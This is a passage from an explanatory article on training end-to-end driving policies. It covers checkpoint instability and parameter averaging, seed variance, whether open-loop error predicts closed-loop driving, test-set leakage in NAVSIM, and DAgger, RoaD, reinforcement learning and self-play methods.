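A shortage of data doesn't explain the swings, because they continued in the second row, where the network never saw the same recording twice. Changing the size of the network didn't remove them either. The usual methods against overfitting mostly widened them, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and stronger weight decay, which makes AdamW shrink the parameters more. Weaker weight decay, however, narrowed the transformer's range from 0.56 to 0.17.

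Changes that reduce noise helped most consistently. A lower learning rate makes each noisy step smaller. The standard settings already lowered the learning rate steadily to zero, so the row in the table shows the effect of lowering it sooner. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, though doubling the batch size wasn't enough to help. Both methods slow training, and a learning rate that is too small or a batch that is too large can make the network perform worse in new situations.

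Averaging the parameters worked best and costs little. Training continues as usual, but the computer also keeps a second copy of the parameters, θ̃, and moves it slightly towards the current ones after each update:

θ̃ ← (1 − γ)θ̃ + γθ

This is an exponential moving average. Because γ is small, the copy θ̃ reflects many recent checkpoints, and much of their noise cancels out. Engineers then use θ̃ in place of the latest θ.

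Block and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model in which performance drops suddenly. Suppose a policy has one parameter and works well within 0.2 of the ideal value but fails completely outside that range. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and gradient noise with a standard deviation of 1 never settles on the ideal value. Its checkpoints scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so roughly 38% of them fail. With γ = 0.01, the averaged parameter has a standard deviation of about 0.07 and fails about 0.3% of the time. The training loss has no such sudden change, so a checkpoint just outside the working range has almost the same loss as one just inside it.

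The benefit of averaging depends on when training stops. With the standard settings, the policy from the final checkpoint walked as well as the expert for both types of network, because the learning rate had fallen almost to zero by then. Averaging made more difference to the final policy when data were limited and the learning rate stayed constant. With 200 recordings, it raised the final reward from 0.60 to 0.85 for the plain network and from 0.60 to 0.82 for the transformer. With only 10 recordings, the final reward stayed below 0.3 with or without averaging. The average also has to be updated often. Updating it only once every 50 steps lowered the final reward to 0.41 for the plain network and 0.20 for the transformer.

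The size of the problem varied with the task. Performance swung about as much for a simulated one-legged hopper as for the walker, but much less for a four-legged figure and a humanoid. A separate check by Daniel Pfrommer found little effect on a simulated two-dimensional quadcopter, whose motion is smooth. A language model with 270 million parameters had a similar problem. When it always picked the most likely next word, checkpoints one update apart produced different text for more than half of the prompts. With averaging, this happened for less than 5% of them.

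It is hard to say where a car would fall in this range. On an open road, its position changes smoothly, much like the quadcopter's, and a few centimetres rarely matter. In traffic, small differences more often change the outcome, such as whether the car clips a parked van or takes a gap at a junction. The mechanism suggests that neighbouring checkpoints would differ most in these situations, but that is a guess until someone drives the same routes with many such checkpoints.

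Block and colleagues used AdamW throughout and changed only its settings, so their experiment doesn't rank optimizers. More momentum, meaning a longer running average of the gradient, helped a little, but the plain network didn't train at all with one of the high-momentum settings. Their results suggest that the learning rate, the batch size and averaging may affect behaviour more than the choice of optimizer does.

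### Same training, different seed

There is more direct evidence from driving about another source of chance, the random seed. The seed is the number a computer uses to generate its random choices in training, including the network's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing only the seed leaves the optimizer, data and loss the same.

Codevilla and colleagues, whose CARLA experiments revealed the inertia problem, trained their network 12 times with Adam and different seeds. They also repeated the test with a network whose image-processing part had first learned to recognize objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This gives that part of the network the same starting parameters in every run. The figures show how much the success rate varied:

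| Traffic | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| Empty town | 23% | 4% |
| Regular traffic | 26% | 12% |
| Dense traffic | 42% | 38% |

Codevilla and colleagues label these figures as variances but give them in percent and describe them as the amount by which the success rate can change, so the exact measure is unclear. A shared starting point made the results much more consistent in an empty town but hardly more so in dense traffic. Codevilla and colleagues suspect that the order of the data explains part of the remaining variation. The simulator also adds some randomness. In dense traffic in a new town, repeated tests of their method had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

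Two of the networks had the same settings, the same 10 hours of data and the same ImageNet-pretrained starting weights, but drove differently because they were trained with different random seeds. One used the throttle harder, seemed to have learned a less general way of braking, and was more likely to rear-end other vehicles. The other crashed less but often stopped for no apparent reason, and more of its attempts ran out of time.

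Variation on this scale makes small improvements hard to interpret. When Codevilla and colleagues trained their network to estimate the car's speed, its performance in regular traffic improved by two percentage points, which could easily be chance. On an older benchmark, they reported the best of five seeds. That is a reasonable way to choose a network, but it overstates how well one training run will do.

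Two papers from 2026 also report results for several seeds. In *CLOVER*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that proposes 64 trajectories and picks the one a learned scorer rates highest. They trained it with three seeds and tested it on NAVSIM, where it scored 94.5 out of 100. The three runs differed by less than 0.02 points. This test was open-loop, on recorded scenes.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MOVER*, tested a method for helping a planner use evidence that changes little over time, such as a waiting pedestrian. Part of their evaluation was closed-loop, on the 220 routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark in CARLA. They trained the planner and two comparison versions with three seeds each:

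| Version | Average driving score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| MOVER | 96.52 | 0.65 |
| Same design, equal weight on all evidence | 95.92 | 0.40 |
| Original planner with matching extra training | 95.58 | 0.42 |

MOVER beat both other versions with every seed. Its average lead over the equal-weight version was 0.60 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.47 to 1.67. Li and colleagues therefore say that the gain is not statistically significant and do not claim that the method makes closed-loop driving safer.

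These two papers don't establish that seeds matter more once a policy controls the car, because their planners, training data and scoring rules all differ. NAVSIM also averages over thousands of short scenes, which reduces chance differences, while Bench2Drive has only 220 routes. The effect would fit the mechanism that Block and colleagues describe, but to isolate it, researchers would have to score the same trained networks with and without the policy controlling the car.

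MOVER's figures give a rough idea of how many training runs a fair comparison of optimizers would need. If further seeds had shown the same average lead and spread, five pairs of runs would have been enough for the confidence interval to exclude zero. Detecting a difference half as large would take many more. Khawaldeh and colleagues compared the losses of 30 networks per optimizer. If they had also let all of these networks drive, they could have shown whether Adam's success on the Jungle Track was typical.

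### Muon

Adam adjusts the step for each parameter separately, while Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together. It averages the matrix's gradient over recent steps and rescales the result so that the update is about equally large in every direction. Faint patterns in the gradient therefore get about as much of the update as the dominant ones.

Researchers disagree about whether this is an advantage. Networks trained with Muon may learn more robust features than those trained with Adam, but they may also lose a useful bias towards simple solutions. Either effect could matter for a car. A bias towards simple solutions helps if the simple rule is to steer back to the lane centre, but hurts if it is to stay stopped whenever the speed is zero. Neither of the two driving comparisons included Muon, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

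## Does a lower training loss predict better driving?

Checking the training loss takes no extra work because the computer already calculates it during training. A closed-loop simulation can take hours for each policy, and a road test takes far longer. If a lower loss reliably meant better driving, engineers could leave most of these tests until the end. Researchers at Waymo found that loss and closed-loop failures both fell as they scaled up training. Other teams have found that a policy's open-loop error can keep falling after its driving has stopped improving. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams varied different things and counted failures differently.

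Most of these studies report the loss on held-out recordings or the displacement error, and few rely on the training loss. The displacement error can be used to compare networks trained with different losses.

### Scaling up one design

Baniodeh and colleagues used AdamW to train 84 versions of their Waymo network, ranging from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each network received the road layout, the traffic lights and the last five seconds of movement around the car, and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

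The team set seven computing budgets, measured in arithmetic operations. Within each budget, they traded network size against the number of training examples and looked for the combination with the lowest loss on held-out driving. With C for the budget, the lowest loss followed

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as the budget grows. Without L∞ this would be a power law, in which multiplying the budget by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. L∞ is the part of the loss that more computing can't reduce. It may reflect how unpredictable traffic is, but Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that limited data and information lost before reaching the network also contribute.

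The best network size grew in proportion to C^0.63, where C is the amount of computing, and the best number of examples grew in proportion to C^0.44. With ten times the computing, the best network therefore has about 4.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. Displacement error also fell as computing increased.

For the closed-loop test, the team briefly retrained the networks to plan only for the car, along a given route. Each network then drove through a set of 30-second simulated scenarios. Some other road users repeated their recorded movements, while learned policies controlled the rest and could react to the car. The number of failed scenarios also fell along a power law with a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

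The definition of failure makes this conclusion less surprising. A scenario failed if the car caused a collision or travelled significantly farther or less far than the human driver had. The two distance conditions measure how much the car differs from the human, as the loss does. A car that waited safely instead of taking a gap that the human took could count as a failure.

The study gives only the total number of failures, so it isn't clear how much safer the larger networks were. Suppose a small network fails 100 scenarios, 80 by making too little progress and 20 by colliding. If a larger network cuts the progress failures to 50 but still collides in 20 scenarios, its total number of failures is 30% lower even though it collides just as often.

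Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, do report collisions separately. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, and left out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses. They trained one policy by behaviour cloning and another by reinforcement learning, with three seeds each. The table shows how often the policies left the road or hit another vehicle in scenes they hadn't trained on:

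| Training scenes | Cloned, off road | Cloned, collisions | Reinforcement, off road | Reinforcement, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.2% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 11.4% | 10.7% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| 20,000 | 7.7% | 6.0% | not trained | not trained |
| 80,000 | 6.5% | 7.3% | not trained | not trained |

Jeon and colleagues found a similar curve to the one in Waymo's study. The cloned policy improved a lot up to 10,000 scenes and hardly at all after 20,000. One possible reason is that its network stayed at 1.4 million parameters, while Waymo's networks grew along with the data. The reinforcement learning policy did better, but it trained on a reward instead of a cloning loss. Its results show that more training and more varied scenes help, but they don't show whether a lower cloning loss predicts better driving.

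Jeon and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a network's internal values where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. In near-collisions, the probe often couldn't predict the dangerous vehicle's position until too late, even for policies with good closed-loop scores. The information may have been present in a form that a linear probe can't read. But the policies also drove worse when the team removed other vehicles at random, which should make driving easier. That suggests they partly relied on other traffic as a cue, much like the policies with causal confusion.

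### Lower error without better driving

The best-known evidence against trusting open-loop error comes from nuPlan, a planning benchmark with about 1,280 hours of recorded driving. Dauner and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and the quality of closed-loop driving, according to a summary in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). In the 2023 nuPlan challenge, the method that ranked first in open-loop evaluation drove poorly in closed-loop evaluation. Dauner and colleagues blamed compounding errors, covariate shift and simulated traffic that doesn't react.

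Those results come from planners of different designs, so many things could explain the mismatch. Two later studies kept the design largely fixed and varied the amount of data.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained an end-to-end network on datasets of 10,000 to 4 million driving demonstrations recorded by the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The largest dataset covers about 30,000 hours. The displacement error was roughly proportional to X^−0.188, where X is the number of demonstrations, so doubling the data cut the error by about 12%.

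For the closed-loop test, the team turned recordings into three-dimensional scenes that the network could drive through. They scored five aspects of the driving:

- Navigation and efficiency improved steadily with more data.
- Compliance with traffic rules improved unevenly.
- Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

Zheng and colleagues point out that the loss has no term for traffic rules, so the network must infer them from what human drivers do. They suspect that safety improved more slowly because small differences from the human's path stop mattering once the path is roughly right. Moving a planned path 10 cm closer to the human's on an empty road lowers the error but prevents no collision. The comparison isn't exact, because the closed-loop test used 100 scenes and the open-loop test used 1,300, and the team had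 not fully aligned the two settings.

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained networks on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. The networks used camera images, the car's current motion and a driving command to plan three seconds ahead. With the smaller of two image networks, doubling the training data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error at the end of the plan from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. The fitted curve implies that a further 5% reduction would take another 273,000 hours of driving data.

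The team then tested some of the networks in a photorealistic simulator, on two stretches of highway with little traffic, where the car mainly had to stay in its lane. The average distance it drove before leaving the road increased with the amount of training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km, which a car covers in 36 seconds at 100 km/h. Using a larger planning network did not help, nor did altering the training images to resemble the simulator's.

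Naumann and colleagues attribute part of the problem to covariate shift. They suggest adding examples of the car returning to the lane centre to the training data, as their NVIDIA colleagues had done in 2016. The test covered only two highway scenarios, though, and networks trained on real images may have performed poorly on simulated ones.

### What happens after the plan runs out

The training loss is calculated over each whole planned trajectory, although the car usually follows only the first part before the planner makes a new one. The loss doesn't measure whether hundreds of successive plans result in a safe drive.

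In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let planners trained on recorded driving control a simulated car for up to 16 seconds. The correlation between the planners' open-loop and closed-loop scores dropped sharply once the simulation lasted longer than the plan. Zhao and colleagues identify two causes. One is that the simulator's images look different from the training images, a problem that an added network could largely correct. The other, which they consider more fundamental, is the mismatch between the training objective and closed-loop driving.

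They then changed how the planners ran, without retraining them. In addition to the image correction, a new rule chose among the proposed trajectories, and the car kept its previous plan unless a new one looked better. The table shows the driving scores in simulated traffic that reacts to the car:

| Planner | Original | With the changes |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | 60.0 | 79.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 45.3 | 62.7 |
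| DiffusionDriveV2 | 31.9 | 54.0 |

Each planner had the same training loss before and after, so the loss can't explain gains of 17 to 22 points.

### A better open-loop score

Some open-loop measures predict driving performance better than displacement error does. One is the score used by NAVSIM, a benchmark with about 12,000 test scenes from nuPlan recordings. The score depends on whether a trajectory would be safe and useful, rather than on how close it is to the human driver's.

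For each scene, the PDM Score is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for drivable area compliance, which means staying on the road. TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress. All five range from 0 to 1, and the benchmark reports the average over all scenes as a score out of 100.

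The formula penalizes a crash much more heavily than excessive caution. A safe and comfortable trajectory with a progress value of 0.8 scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or about 92 points. If it leaves the road, DAC becomes 0 and so does the whole score. A safe trajectory that makes no progress still gets (5 + 2 + 0)/12, or about 58 points.

Wang and colleagues at the engineering company Bosch tested how well this score predicts closed-loop driving by comparing it with results from Bench2Drive, whose short CARLA routes include 44 kinds of interaction with other road users. Bench2Drive's penalties include multiplying the driving score by 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and by 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that finishes the route but does both scores 42.

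They found eight planners with published results on both benchmarks:

| Planner | PDM Score | Progress | No collision | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
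| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two measures put the planners in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The correlation with the driving score was 0.90 for the PDM Score, 0.83 for progress alone, and only 0.45 for the collision measure.

The low figure for collisions doesn't mean that they are unimportant, because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on this measure, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

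SafeDrive, a planner built around detailed safety checks, is the clearest exception. It has the best collision result on NAVSIM and ranks third on the PDM Score, but it ranks only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues think it drives too cautiously and loses points on Bench2Drive for being slow.

Their own data cast doubt on this explanation. They say the scoring rules used for these Bench2Drive results report slow driving separately and don't count it in the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, yet both ranked above it in closed-loop driving. SafeDrive could still be too cautious in traffic that reacts to it, for instance by waiting for gaps that never open, but the published scores don't show whether it was.

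Eight planners are also a small sample. Most of the driving scores come from single runs, and Wang and colleagues estimate that a different seed can change a score by about 5 points, roughly the difference between SafeDrive and WoTE. Several simpler formulas, including NC × DAC × EP, gave the same correlation of 0.90, so the data can't show which is best. The correlation might also weaken as more teams train their planners on the PDM Score itself.

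For displacement error, Wang and colleagues used seven planners and a stricter version of the closed-loop score:

| Planner | Displacement error | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.8 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.4 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.9 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.9 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.6 |

If a lower error meant better driving, ρ would be close to −1. Wang and colleagues give it as −0.36, but this doesn't match their data. Ranking the seven planners on both measures and adding up the squared differences between the ranks gives 64, so

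ρ = 1 − (6 × 64) / (7 × 48) ≈ −0.14

Even this weak relationship depends on TCP, which has the largest error and the lowest driving score. Without TCP, ρ is about +0.37, meaning that planners with larger errors tended to drive slightly better. With so few planners, none of these values is distinguishable from zero. The correction therefore doesn't change Wang and colleagues' conclusion that displacement error is not a reliable way to rank these planners.

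### Comparing sizes and comparing designs

The loss can be a good guide to the best size for one design and a poor guide to which design drives best. Suppose two teams each train a small and a large network, with these made-up results:

| Network | Displacement error | Failed drives |
|---|---|---|
| Design A, small | 1.0 m | 10% |
| Design A, large | 0.8 m | 6% |
| Design B, small | 0.7 m | 14% |
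| Design B, large | 0.6 m | 9% |

Within each design, the network with the lower error fails less often. But both versions of design B fail more often than the large version of design A, despite having a lower error. Across all four networks, the rank correlation between error and failures is zero. One possible explanation is that design B relies heavily on the car's current speed, as VAD did on nuScenes.

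Baniodeh and colleagues similarly argue that earlier studies that found no link between open-loop and closed-loop results usually compared planners with different architectures, sizes and losses, while their Waymo study changed only the scale of one simple design. Wang and colleagues cite the Waymo study as showing that the link doesn't hold between architectures, but it tested only one architecture.

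This accounts for the difference between the Waymo and Bosch results, but not for NVIDIA's. Naumann and colleagues used one basic design throughout, and its error kept falling after its driving had levelled off. The Waymo and NVIDIA studies differed in several ways that could matter. Waymo's networks took lists of road users and road features as input, so the look of simulated images could not affect them. They also trained on far more driving, and Waymo's definition of failure was closer to the training loss. NVIDIA measured only how far the car got before it left the road.

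A falling loss is therefore a reasonable guide when a team enlarges a network it knows well, provided that closed-loop tests at several sizes have confirmed that a lower loss goes with better driving. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between designs. A team also can't use it to choose between neighbouring checkpoints of a single network, because Block and colleagues found that these could have almost the same loss but very different performance.

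### Testing on familiar streets

These comparisons depend on test scenes that are new to the network. But a test scene can be absent from the training data and still show a street that the network saw in training. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes in the first version of NAVSIM lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

They divided the recordings again so that training and test drives came from separate areas. They then trained each planner twice, once on the original training set and once on the new one, and tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither training set contained these scenes, but the original set often contained other drives through the same places.

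| Planner | Original training set | Separate areas | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| Ego-MLP, no sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

The scores are PDM Scores. Ego-MLP can't recognize a street, so its small drop in score gives a rough idea of how much the change in training data matters apart from memory of specific streets. DiffusionDrive's score dropped by an average of 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and by 0.7 points elsewhere.

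The two versions of DiffusionDrive scored 93.8 and 93.3 on the scenes they were trained on, so their fit to the training data gave almost no sign of the 6-point gap between them on the test scenes.

The planners' maps suggest that memory is the cause. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser predict a map of the surroundings as well as a trajectory. After training on the original set, they drew roads hidden from the cameras almost as accurately as visible ones. After training on separate areas, they drew the hidden roads clearly less accurately. Removing the map task from training didn't close the gap in driving scores, so the networks seem to memorize places even without being trained to draw maps.

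Poh and colleagues also discuss a 2026 study by Löwens and colleagues that reached the opposite conclusion. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and found no drop on a test made partly of artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser without Pittsburgh and tested them on original recordings. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The studies used different planners and different kinds of scenes, and it is unclear whether memory also raises scores on re-rendered scenes.

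The four planners ranked in the same order on the new split, but the gaps between their scores changed. DiffusionDrive's lead over Latent TransFuser shrank from 6.4 to 4.2 points, while DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3. Part of the difference between two published scores may therefore come from how well each planner has memorized the test streets.

A robotaxi that drives the same streets every day could benefit from remembering them, but memory can also override what the cameras show. In one test scene, the networks trained on the original set left out a piece of road that was missing from the map labels, although Poh and colleagues say the cameras showed it.

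## How can training expose the car to the results of its own actions?

Behaviour cloning uses only human drives, so training never includes the results of the policy's own actions. In closed-loop training, the policy drives, usually in simulation, and learns from the situations that result. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, an NVIDIA survey by Chitta, Packer and colleagues, distinguishes methods that imitate an expert in these situations from methods that use a reward, though some methods do both.

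### Asking the expert again

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the simplest of these methods. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy by behaviour cloning on the expert's drives.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the existing data, train on all of it, and return to step 2.

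Suppose the expert never strayed more than half a metre from the lane centre, but the first policy drifts out to 1.2 metres. The recordings contain no example of what to do there. One round of DAgger adds such examples by having the expert say how far to steer back. This lowers the policy's error rate in the situations its own driving leads to, and Ross and colleagues' bound for a car that can recover depends on that rate.

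Step 3 is difficult because it requires questioning a human expert repeatedly. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) describes this as impractical for driving because it is expensive and can be unsafe. In simulation, a program can answer instead, but it may base its answers on things the policy can't observe, as the original expert did in the LEAD experiments.

Engineers can do without an expert's answers by perturbing the recordings, as Bojarski and colleagues did with their off-centre images. This takes little effort because the policy doesn't have to drive, but the engineers have to guess which mistakes it will make.

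### Guided drives as new demonstrations

RoaD, short for "rollouts as demonstrations", replaces the expert's answers with a recording of one human drive through the same scene. A rollout is a drive by the policy in simulation. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues at NVIDIA started with a policy trained on 20,000 hours of human driving in 25 countries. The policy uses images from two cameras and the car's recent motion to plan 6.4 seconds ahead.

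They used AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets in three dimensions and renders what the cameras would see from a new position. The training had four steps:

1. Start the simulated car in one of 8,251 reconstructed scenes.
2. At each step, have the policy propose 64 trajectories, and follow the one closest to the human's path over the next two seconds.
3. If even that trajectory is more than 3 metres from the human's on average, blend it gradually into the human's path.
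4. Save the whole drive, and train the policy by behaviour cloning to reproduce it.

The team made three such drives per scene. The guidance keeps the drives good enough to copy, and using the policy's own proposals keeps them close to situations it would reach without the guidance.

They tested the result in 920 other scenes. An incident is a collision or leaving the road, and the percentages are shares of test drives:

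| Training | Distance between incidents | Collisions | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.444 km | 5.3% | 28.3% |
| More behaviour cloning on real recordings | 0.422 km | 6.3% | 27.8% |
| Cloning of human drives shown in the simulator | 0.499 km | 4.6% | 25.8% |
| RoaD | 0.630 km | 2.4% | 21.0% |
| RoaD without guidance | 0.485 km | 5.8% | 25.4% |
| RoaD without the blending in step 3 | 0.503 km | 5.2% | 24.9% |
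| RoaD, second round | 0.661 km | 4.2% | 19.7% |

More behaviour cloning didn't help, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gain. The third row suggests that adapting to the simulator's images explains only a small part of the gain. Without guidance, the policy mostly learns to repeat what it already does, including its mistakes.

The second round increased the distance between incidents but raised the collision rate from 2.4% to 4.2%. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues present this round as a further improvement, which is true of their headline score but not of collisions.

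An incident every 630 metres would be terrible on a real road, but the test scenes were chosen to be difficult. The off-road rate is high partly because the simulator counts only the area between lane markings as drivable. Flaws in the reconstructed scenes also caused some incidents.

### Retraining openpilot

Openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai. It keeps a car in its lane and follows the vehicle ahead while a human supervises, but it can't turn at junctions because its model receives no route. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Southeast University in Nanjing retrained comma.ai's released model to follow a route.

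Training changed about 5% of the model's parameters and left the part that processes camera images unchanged. It began with recordings of human driving, some perturbed, and continued with five rounds based on DAgger in reconstructed scenes. In three of the rounds, the expert was a program with a map. Whenever the car strayed, the program calculated a smooth path that would return it to the route in two to three seconds. In the other two, the model had no path to copy, and training only penalized its plans, mainly for coming within 30 centimetres of a road edge or another road user.

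The team tested the policies in 433 other AlpaSim scenes. A drive scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed 4 metres from its route. Otherwise the score depended on the car's progress, up to a maximum of 1.

| Policy | Average score | Drives scoring zero | Left road or route | Front collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openpilot as released | 0.377 | 247 | 132 | 38 |
| After training on human recordings | 0.766 | 91 | 56 | 15 |
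| After closed-loop training | 0.907 | 35 | 16 | 15 |
| The same, without the speed rule | about 0.76 | 103 | 19 | 76 |

The closed-loop rounds improved the steering but didn't reduce front collisions. The map program never signaled the policy to slow down, so the policy had no new examples of braking to learn from. A hand-written speed rule kept the car from running into others, using openpilot's original estimate of where the vehicle ahead is.

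The perturbed recordings still helped after the policy practised. Removing them from the final training lowered the score by 0.063, even though all the examples from the policy's own drives remained. Removing the examples of steering back to the route lowered it by 0.117. Gao and colleagues suggest that perturbations cover the surroundings of every recorded moment, while practice covers only the places that an earlier policy reached, but they did not test this explanation.

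They also tried training for longer on human recordings. This gave the lowest displacement error of the versions they compared, but also the most additional at-fault failures.

The team used the same 433 scenes to choose its settings, so the score of 0.907 may be too high. A version trained during development came third in NVIDIA's 2026 driving challenge, which used scenes the team could not see. All of these tests took place in simulation and used the modified policy, not the model that openpilot's users have in their cars.

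### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't need anybody to supply the right action. The policy tries something, the simulator works out what happens, and a formula scores the result. Training raises the expected total

J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the drives that the policy might produce.

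The optimizer needs a gradient, but an ordinary simulator can't tell it how a collision depends on each parameter. Policy-gradient methods solve this by letting the policy choose its actions at random. Write π_θ(a|s) for the probability that it chooses action a in situation s. The gradient is then estimated by

g = E[Σ Aₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)]

The factor ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. The advantage Aₜ is the reward that followed the action minus the reward expected in that situation. A second network, called the critic, usually learns to predict this expected reward. An optimizer such as Adam then moves the parameters along g instead of against it, because the aim is to raise J.

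Suppose a car is stopped behind a parked van, and its policy pulls out with a probability of 30% and otherwise waits. The critic predicts a total reward of 5. In one simulated drive the car pulls out, gets past the van and earns a total reward of 8, so the advantage is 3. If a single parameter controls this choice and the learning rate is 0.1, the update raises the probability of pulling out from 30% to about 35%. If the car had instead hit an oncoming vehicle and received a total reward of −10, the advantage would have been −15, and the probability would have dropped to about 13%.

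Behaviour cloning can use almost the same formula, with actions taken from a human and every advantage set to 1. Each update then makes the human's actions more likely. Reinforcement learning can also make an action less likely because it led to a crash, which the car can't learn directly from recordings of a careful driver.

A reward measures how well a drive went, but it doesn't show what the car should have done. A drive may go well by luck, so training needs a great many drives. Several of the studies below use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each batch of drives can change the probability of an action.

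One reason to start with imitation is that an untrained policy leaves the road within seconds and rarely reaches a junction where it could learn to give way. Imitation also teaches habits that are hard to write into a reward formula. A policy trained on reward alone can be safe according to the formula but still swerve, brake abruptly or fail to fit in with other drivers.

### Imitation and reward together

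Waymo researchers combined the two in an early large study. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Training maximized

E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] + λ E[log π_θ(a|s)]

where the second average runs over the recorded human actions and λ sets how much imitation counts. In familiar situations, both terms guide the policy. In situations that the recordings don't cover, it has to rely mainly on the reward.

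The reward covered only safety. It was zero as long as the car stayed at least a metre from other vehicles and from the road edge. The penalty grew to 1 as the gap to a vehicle closed, and to 2 as the car moved from a metre inside the road edge to a metre outside it. The policy had to learn from the human drivers how to follow traffic rules and make progress.

Lu and colleagues used a classifier to rank segments by how likely a collision or near miss was. The table shows the failure rates of policies trained on the hardest 10%. A failure is a collision or leaving the road, and progress is the distance covered compared with the human driver:

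| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than the policy trained by closed-loop imitation, which was also trained in the simulator but without a reward. On ordinary driving it did slightly worse than that policy, and it covered less ground, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly. In a separate experiment, a small reward for progress restored much of the distance without a large rise in failures.

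The failures are hard to interpret because the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. In 15 of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues classified for the combined policy, another vehicle ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been in the recording, and a real driver in that other vehicle might have braked.

### Driving against copies of itself

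In self-play, the same policy controls every vehicle in the simulation, so the traffic reacts to the car and improves as the policy improves. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used this method at Apple to train a driving policy without human data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025).

The Gigaflow simulator ran 38,400 small worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. The maps were randomly distorted versions of eight synthetic road networks with 136 kilometres of road. The policy, a neural network with six million parameters, received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, so the simulator did not need to render images. In less than ten days on eight graphics processors (GPUs), the policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving.

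Gigaflow rewarded each road user for reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and staying centred in the lane, and penalised it for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh movements. It drew the weights of these rewards and penalties at random for every road user and gave them to the policy as inputs. As a result, some drivers were cautious and others ran red lights, and no driver could tell which kind it was facing.

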